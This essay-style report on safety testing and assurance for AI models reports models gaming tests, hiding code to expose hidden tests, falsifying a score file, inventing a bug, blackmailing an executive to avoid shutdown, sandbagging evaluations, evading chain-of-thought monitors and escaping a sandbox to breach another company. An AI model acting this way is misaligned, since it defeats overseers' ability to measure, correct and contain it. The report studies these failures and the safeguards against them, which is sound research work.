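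Models also cheat on tasks that are possible. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

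| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The first treats every cheated task as one the model couldn't do, although it might have done some of them without cheating. The last gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Finding hidden source code takes skill, so this too is redirected reasoning, but the task was meant to measure a different skill. METR adds that the wording of its prompts and instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

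### A representation of desperation

None of these studies of cheating looked inside the model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked Claude to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity, and calculated a vector for each emotion $e$:

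$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activity in stories about that emotion, and $\bar{h}$ is the average across all the emotions. The researchers then removed patterns that also varied in unemotional text. The resulting vector represents the concept of an emotion, and they do not claim that Claude feels anything.

In one impossible task, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers. The tests allowed about a ten-thousandth of a second for 100,000 numbers, and the fastest ordinary method took five times as long. However, all the lists in the tests had evenly spaced numbers, whose sum is simply

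$$\frac{n}{2}\,(\text{first} + \text{last})$$

In one transcript, activity along the "desperate" vector rose as Claude's attempts failed, peaked around when Claude considered a shortcut, and fell after the tests passed.

The researchers tested whether the "desperate" vector affected behaviour by adding it to Claude's activity or subtracting it. Without any change, Claude used the shortcut 30 per cent of the time. Adding the vector at 5 per cent of the typical length of the residual stream raised this to 100 per cent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero. Across seven impossible tasks, the rate of cheating went from about 5 per cent with strong subtraction to about 70 per cent with strong addition. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with rates of about 65 per cent when the researchers subtracted it and 10 per cent when they added it.

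This is the most direct evidence that an internal change can redirect a model's reasoning under pressure. In one example, the added vector led Claude to cheat, though it still worked out that the lists were evenly spaced and found the right formula. It checked only ten numbers before applying the formula, so the function would have given wrong sums for other lists. The text showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting "calm" did leave signs, including capital letters and Claude openly asking whether it was supposed to "CHEAT".

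The experiment doesn't show how much of Claude's ordinary cheating comes from this vector, because adding it may have a stronger effect than anything that happens naturally. The vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it may represent something broader than an emotion, such as a situation in which failure is unacceptable.

Stronger changes can damage reasoning instead of redirecting it. In another test, Claude learned that a company executive, Kyle, was about to have it shut down and that he was having an affair. Claude blackmailed him 72 per cent of the time when the "desperate" vector was added and never when it was subtracted. A small amount of the "angry" vector also increased blackmail, but a large amount reduced it and led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with.

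### Looking for one switch

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* found no single direction in the models' activity that could be used to make them give way to a user or stop them from doing so. The result doesn't rule out a more complicated mechanism, or such a direction in a larger model.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, several emotion vectors affected sycophancy. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested ways to test the claim. Adding the "loving" vector made it call the supposed ability a gift and encourage the user to paint hopeful scenes. Subtracting the vector made it reject the claim more bluntly than usual.

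Adding the "calm" vector made Claude cheat less on impossible tasks but made it more sycophantic, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effects. Subtracting it also led to harsher and more erratic replies, such as telling the painter to see a psychiatrist immediately.

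## What these failures mean for safety testing and assurance

Adding the "calm" vector made Claude cheat less but agree with users more. Testers who measured only cheating or only sycophancy would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the change made Claude safer. Any set of tests leaves out some of the situations a model will meet, so assurance requires arguing from the inputs that testers tried to the ones they didn't.

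How well test results predict a model's behavior on untested cases depends on how the model gets its answers. A model that multiplies using a procedure that works for any numbers will also multiply a pair that nobody tested. But if the model relies on a collection of heuristics, a good score on familiar problems is much weaker evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out these arguments in safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that AI developers do the same. Their paper and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both define a safety case as an argument about safety in a particular context. A model may be acceptably safe for reading invoices but not for running a company's servers.

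### What 3,000 successes show

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

If a model has no failures in $n$ tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is about 0.1 per cent, which may not be low enough. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a model that handles a million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

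The tests also have to be independent, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. If 3,000 questions come from 30 templates, and the model tends to get every version of a template right or every version wrong, the tester effectively has about 30 independent tests. The limit then rises to about 9.5 per cent.

Even with perfect independence, the limit applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose a model errs on 0.1 per cent of familiar inputs and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If a share $u$ of its inputs is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is

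$$E = 0.001\,(1-u) + 0.4\,u$$

| Unfamiliar inputs | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 8.1% |

A developer whose test set contains 1 per cent unfamiliar inputs will measure an error rate of 0.5 per cent. If 20 per cent of the inputs are unfamiliar once people start using the model, the rate will be 8.1 per cent, about 16 times as high, although the model hasn't changed.

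The 40 per cent figure is invented, but a gap of that size is plausible. Claude Opus 4.6, answering quickly, got about 2 per cent of genuine riddles wrong and 65 per cent of altered ones.

The test results would have contained a warning. In 3,000 tests, 30 of them on unfamiliar inputs, the model would make about 15 errors, about 12 of them on the unfamiliar inputs. The tester would see this pattern by sorting the errors by familiarity, but not from a single average. The estimated error rate on unfamiliar inputs would still be rough, since 12 errors in 30 tests is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 59 per cent. The tester would also need a way to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to the model, which is difficult when its training data is secret.

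If the model applied one procedure to everything, its two error rates would be nearly equal, and the mix of inputs would hardly affect its overall error rate. So evidence about how a model reaches its answers can add to a safety case even when testers already know its accuracy.

### Where test results have failed to carry over

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from more than 100 experts, states that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*). According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, the report explains that current evaluations often fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world. Scores are sometimes inflated, and test environments sometimes differ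 too much from real use.

According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also describes models as less dependable on projects with many steps and in unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts. A test set of short English questions would leave out all of these conditions.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this problem in one of the company's own models, which was trained for long tasks. Limited internal use exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, and found that doing better on them also led to safer behaviour in use. It now recommends that evaluations match the mix and length of tasks in real use. That would narrow the gap in the calculation above, but an evaluation built from an incident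 tests for a kind of failure somebody has already seen.

### Making the unfamiliar inputs on purpose

Testers don't have to wait for incidents. They can estimate the error rate on unfamiliar inputs directly by writing such inputs themselves.

Matched pairs do this for altered content. If a model gets both halves of 300 independent pairs right, it probably fails on fewer than 1 per cent of alterations of that kind. The result doesn't extend to kinds of alteration that nobody tested. A model that correctly says a night has passed when the cowboy leaves on Monday may still struggle when a medical exam question no longer lists the right answer.

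Testers can run the same task at every length up to the longest they expect in use. They shouldn't extrapolate beyond that, because the models that Dai and Fan tested usually went from counting well to counting badly within a narrow range. They should also test with the same harness (the software around the model) as the finished product, since a different one can change a model's score as much as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Few organisations can afford to run thousands of tasks that each take many hours, and 30 long tasks without a failure give the same weak upper limit on the failure rate as the 30 templates, 9.5 per cent.

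Tests can also include pressure, such as a user who objects for 25 turns or a goal that the model can't meet. A set of solvable programming tasks would not have revealed how often models cheat on impossible ones. But the wording of a prompt can greatly change these rates, so testers need to try many versions of it.

None of these tests puts a reliable limit on failures caused by an attacker. A failure rate is an average over inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that works and can use it repeatedly.

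### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of extreme pressure tests is that they tend to look contrived. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* warns that some models can tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic team behind the Jacobian lens tested whether this recognition affects behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario like the one about Kyle, the executive it could blackmail. As Claude read the emails, "leverage" and "threat" appeared in J-space, but so did "fake" and "fictional". Claude never blackmailed anyone in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

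The researchers then ablated the J-space directions for a list of words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Afterwards, Claude identified the test in only 3 per cent of attempts and tried blackmail in 13 of 180 (about 7 per cent).

By the $3/n$ rule, the original 180 attempts would have put the rate of blackmail below about 1.7 per cent. The attempts weren't fully independent, because they came from only six prompts. The larger problem is that this limit covers only situations that Claude tends to recognise as artificial, and the rate may be higher in situations that it takes to be real.

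The experiment doesn't tell us what that rate is, because real situations don't involve removing part of the model's activity, and removing "fake" may also impair Claude's judgement in ways unrelated to tests. Claude still refused in most of the altered attempts, typically because it considered blackmail wrong, so recognising the test explains only part of its good behaviour. Even a partial effect matters for a safety case, because a perfect score can depend on the model recognising the test.

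### How far interpretability reaches

The transcripts alone would have shown that Claude often mentioned the test, but not that this helped keep it from blackmail. The same team found other cases where the lens revealed something the text didn't. In a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in J-space as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word connected with deception. In another case, Claude was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as Claude typed the false values.

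These examples show that interpretability can expose misbehaviour. But the team selected them, so they don't show how often the lens would miss a similar case or raise a false alarm.

Safety cases usually need general claims, such as that a model won't invent bugs, and these are much harder to support. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. Their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts that resisted analysis may also be the unfamiliar ones, where assurance is most needed.

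The Jacobian lens is quicker to use, and a worrying readout is a good reason to investigate. But the lens can miss harmful behaviour that has become automatic, so a readout with no warning signs is weak evidence of safety.

Interpretability could contribute more by testing whether a model uses the same method on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could swap an intermediate result, as they swapped "spider" for "ant", and compare how often the answer changes as expected on each kind of input. Similar success rates would support extending test results from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison for each subject, since swaps in J-space usually worked for countries but not for number words.

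### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring examines the inputs a model receives in deployment, so test inputs don't need to resemble them. But it depends on the monitor, which developers have usually tested on known kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and further agents can examine the full transcript before a person decides what to do. A probe can be useful here even if the model doesn't use the information it detects, as long as its readings correlate with misbehaviour.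 That correlation may not hold on unfamiliar inputs.

When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it strengthened the system, so an incident in September is better evidence. A model in training got onto the internet through a misconfigured network service, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

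Part of this monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, where cheating is easy to catch only if the model writes that it intends to cheat. OpenAI's term for how readily a model's reasoning reveals such behavior is "monitorability". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

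Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast, a trade publication, puts Sol's score for this control at 16.1 per cent and Astra's at 60.9 per cent. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

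OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed the model to evade. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell on the company's standard evaluations.

This makes some of OpenAI's good news about Astra harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or it may have misbehaved just as often while the monitors caught, say, 40 per cent of cases instead of 80. OpenAI's monitors check actions as well as reasoning, and actions are harder to hide, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the number of flags alone can't show how much.

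Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends its activity through the same layers more than once before producing a token. This lets the model do more computation without written steps. Until now, written steps have been the usual way to get more computation from a fixed number of layers. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in ways that people can't read at all.

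### Safety cases before training

The July and September incidents happened before any release, so a safety case written at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because the way AI models develop new abilities makes the models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

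The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover alignment training (teaching the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. Two of the measures address problems that researchers have found in tests. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also keep automated graders, the programs that score a model's attempts during training, from seeing the model's chain of thought. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning could teach a model to stop writing it down while continuing to act on it.

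The proposal covers only training with reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about its reliance on listing risks. The same concern applies to test sets, since neither covers what nobody thought of.

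By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and had agreed to let four outside organisations examine parts of its work. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the arrangements. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
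- Strong tests do not lead them to do it.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence could show each of these claims to be false, as a safety case requires. The last claim looks the most vulnerable after the results on Astra. Another organisation, Transluce, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's evaluations, which affect how widely their results apply.

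Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but criticises their limited access. The projects are short, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers adopt common safety checks, starting with monitorability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, the company hasn't yet said what level a model would have to reach or how it would pass.

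### Relying on systems that nobody fully understands

One could object that this is too much to require. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Engineers also rely on components they can't fully explain, provided the tests match the conditions of use and a failure does limited damage. On this view, developers should improve their tests and safeguards and leave the question of reasoning to researchers.

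Ordinary testing can be useful even without an explanation of how a model works. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised.

The objection is also right about many everyday uses of language models. A company that uses a model to copy dates and totals from its suppliers' invoices can test it on a random sample of last month's invoices, check a new sample every month and have a person look at any invoice that doesn't add up. Because the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones, the 0.1 per cent limit holds in real use, whether the model matches patterns or follows a procedure, and a mistake does little harm. Something similar holds for mathematical proofs that a program such as Lean can check, because a bad proof wastes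 only computing time.

People bring new kinds of problem to a general assistant, and as they come to trust it they may give it longer and riskier ones, so existing tests gradually stop matching how people use it. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently, which a drug in a clinical trial can't do.

Containment is also difficult when the system can look for ways out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and combines several kinds of protection. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology site's account of the same policy, adds that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. OpenAI has also built a control that can halt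 a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Combining protections helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If a checker catches 95 per cent of the errors made by the model that errs on 8.1 per cent of inputs in use, only 0.4 per cent of inputs produce an undetected error. But if the checker is another language model that catches 95 per cent of errors on familiar inputs and only half of those on unfamiliar ones, the figure is 4 per cent. A developer can check which figure is closer by testing the checker on the same unfamiliar inputs that caused the original model to fail.
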